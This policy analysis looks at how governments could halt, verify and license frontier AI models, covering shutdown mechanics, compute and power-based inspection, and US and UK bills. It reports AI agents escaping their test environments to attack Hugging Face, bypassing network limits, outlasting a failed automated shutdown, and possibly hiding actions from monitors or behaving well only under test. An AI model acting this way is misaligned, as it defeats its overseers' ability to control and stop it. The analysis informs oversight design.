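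Commerce's advantage was speed. Its letter took effect within hours, whereas Florida was still waiting for a ruling in November. But an order can take effect quickly without being secret. The NRC has to give reasons even for an immediately effective order, and the notice that stopped the Northern Endeavour specified what the operator had to repair. A similar notice to Anthropic could have described the bypass, specified the test that the new safeguards had to pass and identified who would run it, with dangerous details kept confidential. The suspension might not have been any shorter, but rival developers would have learned what to fix in their own models.

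A department that can issue an order at its own discretion can also withdraw it just as easily. Lawyers interviewed by Slaughter and May report questions about whether such decisions depend on the personalities of a few officials, several of whom have left. The Commerce Department also has an interest in strengthening America's leadership in AI, which Lutnick gave as one of the aims when he announced that the department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Britain's Department of Energy lost its offshore safety role because of a similar conflict of interest.

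## What a halt order could stop in practice

The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, and users lost both models that evening. The models still existed, and Fable 5 was back in use 19 days later. A halt order can quickly stop a service that one company runs for its customers. It is harder to enforce on work inside the company and can do little about weights the public has already downloaded.

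### What remains after a shutdown

A nuclear reactor stays dangerous after it shuts down. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, about 6 to 7% of full power at first and around 0.5% a day later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts falling to 15 the next day, so the operator must keep cooling the fuel. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

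Unlike a shut-down reactor, a model that nobody is running needs no cooling, but it is much easier to restart. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive and takes about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can restart the model, whereas nobody can keep a restarted nuclear power station secret for long. An order to stop an AI model therefore has to cover the stored weights as well as the computers running them.

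### From the training run to released weights

| Stage | Who must act | How fast it can stop | What remains | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | The developer, or the cloud company that owns the computers | Minutes | Saved copies of the partly trained model | Computing records, power use, cloud companies' reports |
| Reinforcement learning | The developer | Minutes, if its controls work | Saved copies, and anything the model changed on other systems | Records of computing jobs and tool use |
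| Testing | The developer and any outside testers with access | Minutes for one test, longer to find them all | The model and the test results | Test records, resident evaluators |
| Internal deployment | The developer | Minutes for a shared service, longer for automated work that depends on it | The model, and possibly staff access to other copies | Access records, interviews, resident evaluators |
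| Hosted access | The developer | Hours, as in June | The model, which the developer can switch back on | Trying to use the service, then checking its records |
| Partners' clouds | Each cloud company | Hours or days, depending on its contracts and systems | A copy on each partner's computers | Trying each service, cloud companies' reports |
| Released weights | Everyone who has a copy | No reliable way to stop them | Copies in unknown hands | No complete check, only searches of hosting sites and large clouds |

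Developers routinely stop and restart training runs. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of one main training run, mostly because of faults. After an interruption, the developer resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. If a halt order comes late in the run, the latest checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model would have been.

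Reinforcement learning is harder to stop cleanly because the model acts while it learns. It attempts tasks, often with software tools, and the training program adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. If the model has reached a system outside the laboratory, ending the run does not undo what it did there, and the developer must also cancel any passwords or connections the model obtained. The same is true of tests with tools, such as the one from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

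A developer can switch off a model for its staff as easily as for its customers, but outsiders are less likely to notice if staff keep using it. Its engineers may also rely on the model for routine work, such as writing and checking code, which would give them a reason to ask for exceptions.

Cloud companies complicate a halt order that names only the developer. Amazon tells customers of Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, that the developers have no access to the accounts in which Amazon runs their models. A developer can ask Amazon to switch off a model but cannot do so itself. A government that wants a quick halt therefore has to send the order to every company that hosts the model.

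In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its first Llama model with researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. A regulator that wants to be able to stop a model completely therefore has to act before the developer releases the weights, and has to make sure nobody can steal them.

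### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, after its agents escaped their test environments. Immediately after the July attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each remaining kind of work separately.

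OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued so that OpenAI could test its safeguards. The statement announced no halt to main training runs or to the products customers were using. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* fairly calls the pause narrower than the word implies.

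The September pause was broader. After an agent bypassed network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected run and decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Inference means running a model to get output from it. The wording could mean that OpenAI paused all training of these models, or only training that involved tools. A company can leave that unclear in a voluntary statement, but an inspector would need to know.

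OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three days earlier, responding to Florida's request for an injunction, its spokesperson had said the company would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement of the restart to 23 October, three weeks after work resumed.

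OpenAI made good use of the pause by setting teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which they used to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults before restarting. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists.

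The company also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The process can take an hour, and fast agents can do a lot in that time. On 20 September an automated shutdown failed and a model kept running for more than two hours, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

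### How an inspector could check a halt

An inspector could start with the developer's computing records. A large cluster has a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips and records how long each job uses them. If 100,000 chips run for a day, the total is 2.4 million chip-hours. If the permitted jobs account for 2 million of those, the developer has to explain the other 400,000.

If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing time is enough for

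400,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5.8 × 10^23 operations.

At that rate, a developer would need almost six months to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and would struggle to hide a main training run for that long. But a run of 10^24 operations to improve an existing model would take less than two days. Computing records are therefore much better evidence about large runs than about small ones.

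The developer keeps these records and could label a forbidden job as a permitted one. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would have to show inspectors a training history that could have produced it. This would require changes to the chips' built-in software and a reliable record of who owns which chips. Setting it up would take several years, so a regulator could not introduce it in an emergency.

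Power use is harder to falsify, because an electricity company can measure it from outside. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the same cluster draws 140 megawatts, and a sudden fall would support a claim that the cluster had stopped. A steady load is more ambiguous, since the developer may have switched the chips from training to serving customers. Swings in power use can still be a sign of training. Meta reported that its cluster's power use could jump or fall by tens of megawatts when thousands of chips paused or resumed together. But a developer could hide these swings by giving the chips meaningless work during the pauses.

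When a developer rents its computers, the cloud company keeps its own records of what it supplied and billed. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report certain large training runs by foreign customers. Such reports would help verify a halt, but the big cloud companies are not neutral, since Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. Even so, Amazon reportedly took its concerns about Fable 5 to the government, and Anthropic lost sales as a result.

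None of these checks shows what a model is doing inside a permitted job. An inspector would need to be in the building, like those the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants, or have direct access to the developer's systems. In September Amodei proposed outside evaluators with permanent access to AI developers. They could compare the records with what they see, talk to engineers and notice when staff quietly make an exception. They can enforce a halt only if their access is compulsory. Fladgate notes that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

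Even honest records may be incomplete. In October two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the nonprofits that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An inspector checking a halt would need some evidence the model could not alter, such as data from the power meter or from network equipment outside its reach.

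### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a federal power to order a halt. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. The company must also offer such technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a company that trained a model only for its own use would be exempt.

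Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a similar duty. The government would not get direct control, but the secretary of homeland security could order companies to take these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

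The secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if nobody is hurt. An incident also counts if a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage.

Two events in 2026 show the limits of this definition. The bypass in Fable 5 would probably not have qualified, because it let people misuse the model, whereas the definition covers what a system does against its makers' intentions. OpenAI could have argued that the July attack did not qualify either, since the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government would have had a good reply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs.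 But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a legal dispute over the term could have continued while the agents were still running.

The bill also never mentions training runs. The secretary could probably still order a developer to stop one, because the order only has to be proportionate and the measures the bill lists are only examples. The developer might argue that a half-trained model is not yet a system the bill covers.

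A company that receives an order must act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users and confirm that it has complied. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the company restart a safe model, but the weights could still be stolen. The department must verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another technical review. This verification requirement is the strongest part of the bill, because without it the department would have to rely on the company's own confirmation for many halts.

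A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This is much better protection than Anthropic had in June. But the bill does not set an end date for an order or specify what a company must prove to have it lifted.

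The maximum fine for breaching an emergency order is $20 million a day, which is about 11% of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $65 billion a year. If the order would stop a larger share of its sales, the company would lose less money by defying it and paying the fine. The fine alone might therefore not be enough to make the company comply, but the department could ask the attorney general to go to court, where defiance would become riskier.

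Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the incident can at most explain why the bill attracted attention. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes more serious objections. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough against a cyberattack. He also expects companies to do no more than meet the official standard, when they might otherwise compete on safety.

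Thierer is probably right about speed, since three officials would have to confer while AI agents kept working at machine speed. The bill's main benefit would therefore be to make companies build the controls in advance. Competition has not clearly produced reliable controls so far. His second objection is a good reason to test whether a shutdown works instead of only checking that the company has the required equipment.

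California Governor Newsom signed an order on 18 September to advance a "kill switch" for rogue frontier models and gave an expert group two months to recommend stronger state laws.

### Britain decides against a shutdown power

British legislators tried to add a similar power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment from Labour MP Alex Sobel would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an emergency. Its supporters had in mind catastrophic risks to people's lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an emergency power in the House of Lords.

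The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

This objection holds for models that run abroad, as most of the leading ones do, but it is weaker against a power over computers in Britain. If agents in a British data centre were attacking hospitals, ministers would want to stop them even if the same model remained available in California. The better objection to Sobel's proposal is that a data centre serves many customers, so closing it could also cut off the hospitals. A law could avoid some of this disruption by requiring ministers to stop a single system first and close the data centre only if that failed.

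The government had not ruled out narrower measures. A week before the refusal, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 19 October the government instead proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

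In the opinion article *Cyber security*, Miller, a member of the company HelmGuard, describes the resulting clause as a power to gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. HelmGuard found one of its own agents trying to fetch secrets from its live systems, but this would not have counted as an incident because the company's defences stopped the attempt. Britain would learn more about some accidents but gain no new way to halt the system that caused them.

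### What stopping costs

In June, the trusted partners using Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity lost a tool that helped them find flaws before attackers could. If attackers could get similar help from other companies' models, as Anthropic's tests suggested, the halt left defenders worse off.

A halt becomes more disruptive as it covers more systems. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, points out that large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services. Shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. The article recommends cancelling that agent's access to particular systems instead. This is sensible for a misbehaving office assistant, but a bank cannot do it for an agent that belongs to somebody else and has already broken in. The AI Kill Switch Act would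 also have officials consider smaller steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version.

Stopping a training run doesn't interrupt service to any customer. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle costs $4.8 million a day, or about $53 million for a halt as long as OpenAI's in September. The developer would lose less if it used the chips for other work, and more if the delay reduced its sales. Safeguards that let work continue are also expensive, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

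Regulators therefore have to trade ease of checking against disruption to outsiders. Anyone can check a halt to hosted access by trying to log in, but outsiders bear much of the burden of that halt. A halt to training or internal use affects outsiders little, but is the hardest for them to check.

Rivals can keep operating during either kind of halt. This matters much more when the danger comes from criminals, who can switch to another company's model, than when it comes from the developer's own agents. Stopping OpenAI's agents in July would have protected Hugging Face from them whatever other companies were doing. A long halt on one developer would also raise the worry Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge, that careless rivals would then set the pace.

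### Restart conditions that officials could test

OpenAI set two conditions for ending its September pause: validating that it had closed the gap in its network controls, and carrying out more red-teaming. An outsider could test the first by trying to get through the same gap. The second has no pass mark, so the company could meet it by running the tests, whatever they found. A regulator would want to specify the result as well, such as an independent team failing to reach the internet with a fixed amount of time and computing power.

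A regulator could also test Anthropic's claim in June that its new classifier blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. If an attack gets through with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is about 0.049. A regulator that saw 300 failed attempts in a row could therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 succeed. Real attackers learn from their failures and try something new, so the test would provide little evidence about methods it didn't include.

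The same calculation shows how many drills a shutdown system needs. After 20 successful drills, a regulator could be 95% confident only that the system fails less than about 14% of the time. After 60, the limit falls to about 5%. The regulator could require unannounced drills, with a maximum time for stopping every copy of a model and cancelling its access to other systems. It could also plant fake violations and count how many the developer's monitoring catches.

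Some conditions cannot be tested this way. OpenAI said in August that it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as intended, before it started its largest reinforcement learning run. That aim is sensible, but researchers have no agreed measure of alignment, and a model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

A halt order could list the conditions that officials can test. But for alignment, someone would have to read the developer's argument and judge whether it was good enough.

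## Proposals for a power to block models, and the objections

Officials can judge a developer's safety argument and act on their judgment only if a law authorises them to do both. Proposals since 2023 range from official tests whose results a company may ignore to life sentences for building certain kinds of AI.

### Licences for computers, training and release

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published in July 2023, made an early case for licences. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that nobody can reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. It recommended safety standards, compulsory registration and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Two months earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the US Senate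 that he favoured an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI work.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) identifies three stages that a government could license: assembling the computers, training the model and releasing it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence for training and another for release. The conditions could include protection against theft, regular tests during training, and monitoring after release. A government could instead require a licence only for release, and review at that point how the company had trained the model. This would be simpler to run, but the review would come too late if a foreign state had already stolen the weights.

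The campaign group ControlAI has a more detailed plan for Britain. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the government's AI Security Institute into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Data centres and cloud companies would need another if their computers could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A company building a product on a licensed model would need the third, which it would get automatically if the product did not make the model significantly more capable. A new board could order the shutdown of any model or application.

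A data centre running at exactly 10^17 operations a second would take 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the training threshold. The computing licence would cover operators with only a few hundred modern chips, and most of these operators will never train a frontier model. The low computing threshold would make it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it among small data centres, but the regulator would have many more licensees to supervise. The plan sets no deadline for decisions and describes no appeal.

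### Anthropic's proposal for tests backed by a ban

In an essay published on 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the US government forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei thought disclosure laws were no longer enough after Claude Mythos Preview had shown what a frontier model could do to cybersecurity. He compared the system he wanted to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before airlines can use them.

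The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to hire an independent evaluator to review their assessments of four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could act if a required document or evaluation was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

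The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic presents these remedies, and the safeguards against their misuse, as options for legislators. One safeguard would require the agency to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could first issue a temporary order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers could challenge remedies through fast-track judicial review.

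Anthropic's framework is weaker than the comparison with aircraft implies. An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the aviation authority has certified it, but a developer under the framework could publish its test results and release the model the same day. The agency would be roughly like a regulator that receives a chemical site's plan and may object.

Under another option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a risk. If a company like Amazon reported a way around a model's safeguards after release, officials might have to wait for the developer or its evaluator to agree that the danger was significant. The choice of evaluator would therefore matter. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that the industry pay them through a common fund. The researchers in Gujarat used a similar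 arrangement to make pollution auditors more honest.

### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June. Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, reproduces the text and examines it clause by clause. Under the plan, once the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. OpenAI had moved a long way from the revocable licence that Altman described in 2023.

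The law would also set CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if CAISI could examine two models in time and three companies each submitted one, the third could be released untested. Khan objects that the requirement would constrain developers least when the agency was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Developers would then have a reason to want a well-staffed agency, whereas under OpenAI's rule they would lose nothing if it were understaffed.

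The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers would have to hand over whatever officials requested, including code, training data and weights, and could not deploy a model without complying. The fine for breaking this rule would be at least $1 million a day.

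The bill makes release depend on taking part in the tests, not on passing them. Officials could still keep a model off the market until they had the material they wanted, which California's attorney general cannot do. For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, the minimum fine would be only about 0.6% of daily revenue, so a court would probably have to set a much higher one to deter it. The bill went to a Senate committee after its introduction in September 2025.

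### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order earlier, based on a preliminary determination. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* says the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

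Because the power covers development and internal use, it could have applied to the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face, but it is less clear whether that attack presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on a discussion forum, the bill would require developers to report any loss of control of a model, even if it hurt nobody, but would let the government act only on large events. Officials could therefore learn of many smaller escapes and still lack grounds to prevent another.

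Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their protections before a catastrophe is imminent. The American nuclear regulator hesitated to shut Davis-Besse under a much lower standard, and officials who had to sign a finding of imminent catastrophe would probably hesitate longer.

The bill relies on private verification organisations for everyday supervision. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce would license them to assess developers' practices, and that a company defying the government could face civil or criminal penalties. The government could also revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable, but developers would not hold licences themselves.

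In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, also before Congress, would give the homeland security secretary a similar emergency power, but only after an incident.

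### Bills to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who wanted a power to shut down data centres, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage British security because it can overcome or get round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Developing one intentionally or recklessly would carry a maximum sentence of life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

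The draft is also meant to stop companies long before they build such a system. It makes automated AI research a crime and requires the home secretary to prescribe precautions against improving certain AI skills, including hacking and manipulating people. If a company's work materially improves one of those skills, the draft presumes a substantial risk that the work is helping to develop superintelligence. Almost every frontier developer would have to change its business to comply, since a model that gets better at writing software usually also gets better at finding flaws in it.

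The home secretary could issue a suspension notice to anyone reasonably believed to be breaking the law, or likely to break it, if the activity risked contributing to superintelligence. The home secretary could also issue an emergency direction, even without a breach, on a reasonable belief that a listed skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to British security and that a direction was necessary. Each direction could last up to six months, and the home secretary could renew it after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament reasons. The draft has no appeal clause, so a company would have to seek judicial review.

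Work done entirely abroad would be legal. But the draft treats an activity as British if a substantial part of its technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain, so it could cover a training run that Google DeepMind's staff in London managed on American computers. The bill would also require ministers to seek a worldwide ban, and Sobel wants Britain to make AI safety part of its G20 presidency next year.

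The bill is unlikely to become law. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual MPs rarely do, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support this one.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September. According to their summary, the act would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for 20 years, and companies would face a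 "corporate death penalty".

The pause has no end date. Khan points out that in 2022 Congress ordered companies running critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count. If the new agency took as long to write its rules, the pause would hold up American developers for four years, and they would lobby hard to speed up the agency or abolish it. According to WLRN, the sponsors had not formally introduced the bill by 16 September.

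| Proposal | Who can act | Test | Main limits on the decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licences | A British regulator and its board | Safe enough to train or use | None set out | Campaign proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | A US agency, perhaps only through a court | A procedural failure, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Agency may be unable to act on its own assessment, and developers get fast-track review | Company proposal |
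| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, which can only test and advise | None for release | Developer may release if CAISI misses its deadline | Company proposal |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Whether the developer takes part in testing | No pass mark for the model | Introduced in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding, though a provisional order can come first | In a House committee in September 2026 |
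| Sobel's bill | Home secretary | Material risk to British security, for an emergency direction | Six months at a time, with no appeal clause | Introduced, without government support |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A new US agency | Superintelligence, or any advanced development during the pause | Pause lasts until the agency has rules | Announced, not yet introduced by mid-September 2026 |

### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

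Many people who want a licence for AI have in mind the system for medicines, in which a drug company must run trials and permission to sell depends on the results. Carpenter (2024) calls this approval regulation and doubts that a simple version would suit frontier AI. One difficulty is defining the product. A pill has the same ingredients in every packet, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or let it work on a problem for longer, any of which may change what it can do.

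Carpenter is also concerned about deep uncertainty over the possible harms, risks that can spread from one person to another, and the number of companies involved. A drug trial can estimate how often patients suffer a side effect, but nobody can yet estimate how often a new model will escape its developer's control. Patients accept some of a drug's risk, while the victims of an AI-assisted epidemic might never have used the model.

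These are good reasons not to copy a drug trial, but they are weaker objections to safety cases, because a developer could return to the regulator when new tools undermined an assumption in its safety argument. Offshore operators already do this before a major change.

The uncertainty is harder to answer. Doubt was enough to refuse the Tsuruga 2 reactor, but an AI regulator that refused a model whenever it had doubts might never approve an advanced one. The regulator would need a more practical test, such as whether the developer could detect a failure and stop the model before it did serious damage. Carpenter also expects experience with other AI rules and better evaluations to help with some of these problems.

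### Incumbents and weak regulators

President Trump wondered in September why the leaders of an industry would ask for rules that might drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A cynical answer is that the rules would hurt their smaller rivals more. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.03% for one earning $65 billion. Smith warns that excessive rules could keep a few powerful companies dominant, and Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just before it catches up with the leaders.

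A revenue or spending threshold removes much of this burden from small companies, and the government could charge larger ones for the reviews in proportion to their income. Khan identifies a subtler advantage for the leading companies in OpenAI's plan, under which CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it was testing and rely partly on their measurements. A company that helps decide what counts as dangerous may gain more from that influence than from any fee that burdens its rivals.

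CAISI would need the companies' help because it doesn't have enough experts of its own. According to Khan, a House draft of the FRONTIER Act's parent package implied a budget of about $100 million a year. Khan thinks salaries and secure computing facilities would strain that budget more than running tests would. Most people with the right experience work or have worked for the developers, so an agency would also need rules on conflicts of interest and on moving between government and industry.

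The small number of companies makes the job easier. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so $100 million would allow $20 million for each, though CAISI has other work too. She suggests that government staff could do the assessments themselves, which might be quicker than creating and licensing a new profession of private evaluators. Her main worry is that Congress could override state laws before CAISI has working tests, leaving nothing effective in their place.

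A weak agency with a veto might approve plans without proper scrutiny, as the American offshore regulator did with BP's spill plan, and give the company and the public false confidence. Or it might delay a safe model because nobody on its staff is confident enough to approve it.

### Political misuse and free speech

A government could use the power to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favoured. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* quotes Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, describing American decisions during the June suspension as "very ad hoc". The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will and who also promotes the AI industry. An official who had to make a written finding under a published test could still act for political reasons, but a court would have the finding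 to examine.

Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and to ignore anything unrelated to their risks or evaluations. Limiting officials to a short list of violations also makes it harder for them to invent a pretext for blocking a model. But the same limits would delay an honest official who spotted a danger that the evaluator had missed. Emergency orders that expire unless a court confirms them are a better compromise, because officials can act on their own suspicion for a few days but cannot keep a model off the market without evidence.

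The US Constitution may require something similar. American courts are hostile to prior restraint, which means banning speech before anyone has heard it. In the 1990s the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a second decision.

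A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights could make a similar argument, although people can't read weights the way they read source code. A company that rents out access to a model would probably have a weaker claim against a rule on dangerous abilities, because the rule would concern what the product does.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests how to draft a law that is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court quickly, prove that the film is unprotected and restrain it only briefly in the meantime. Anthropic's option of enforcement through the courts is close to this procedure. An ordinary licence, which keeps a product off the market until the regulator is satisfied, would be more vulnerable to such a challenge if judges treated releasing a model as speech.

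### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most of these proposals use computing power to decide which models to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should instead cover large developers as companies, for example those whose annual spending on AI research passes a certain level. Their main evidence is o1, which they say OpenAI released shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It improved on earlier models largely by taking longer over each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming.

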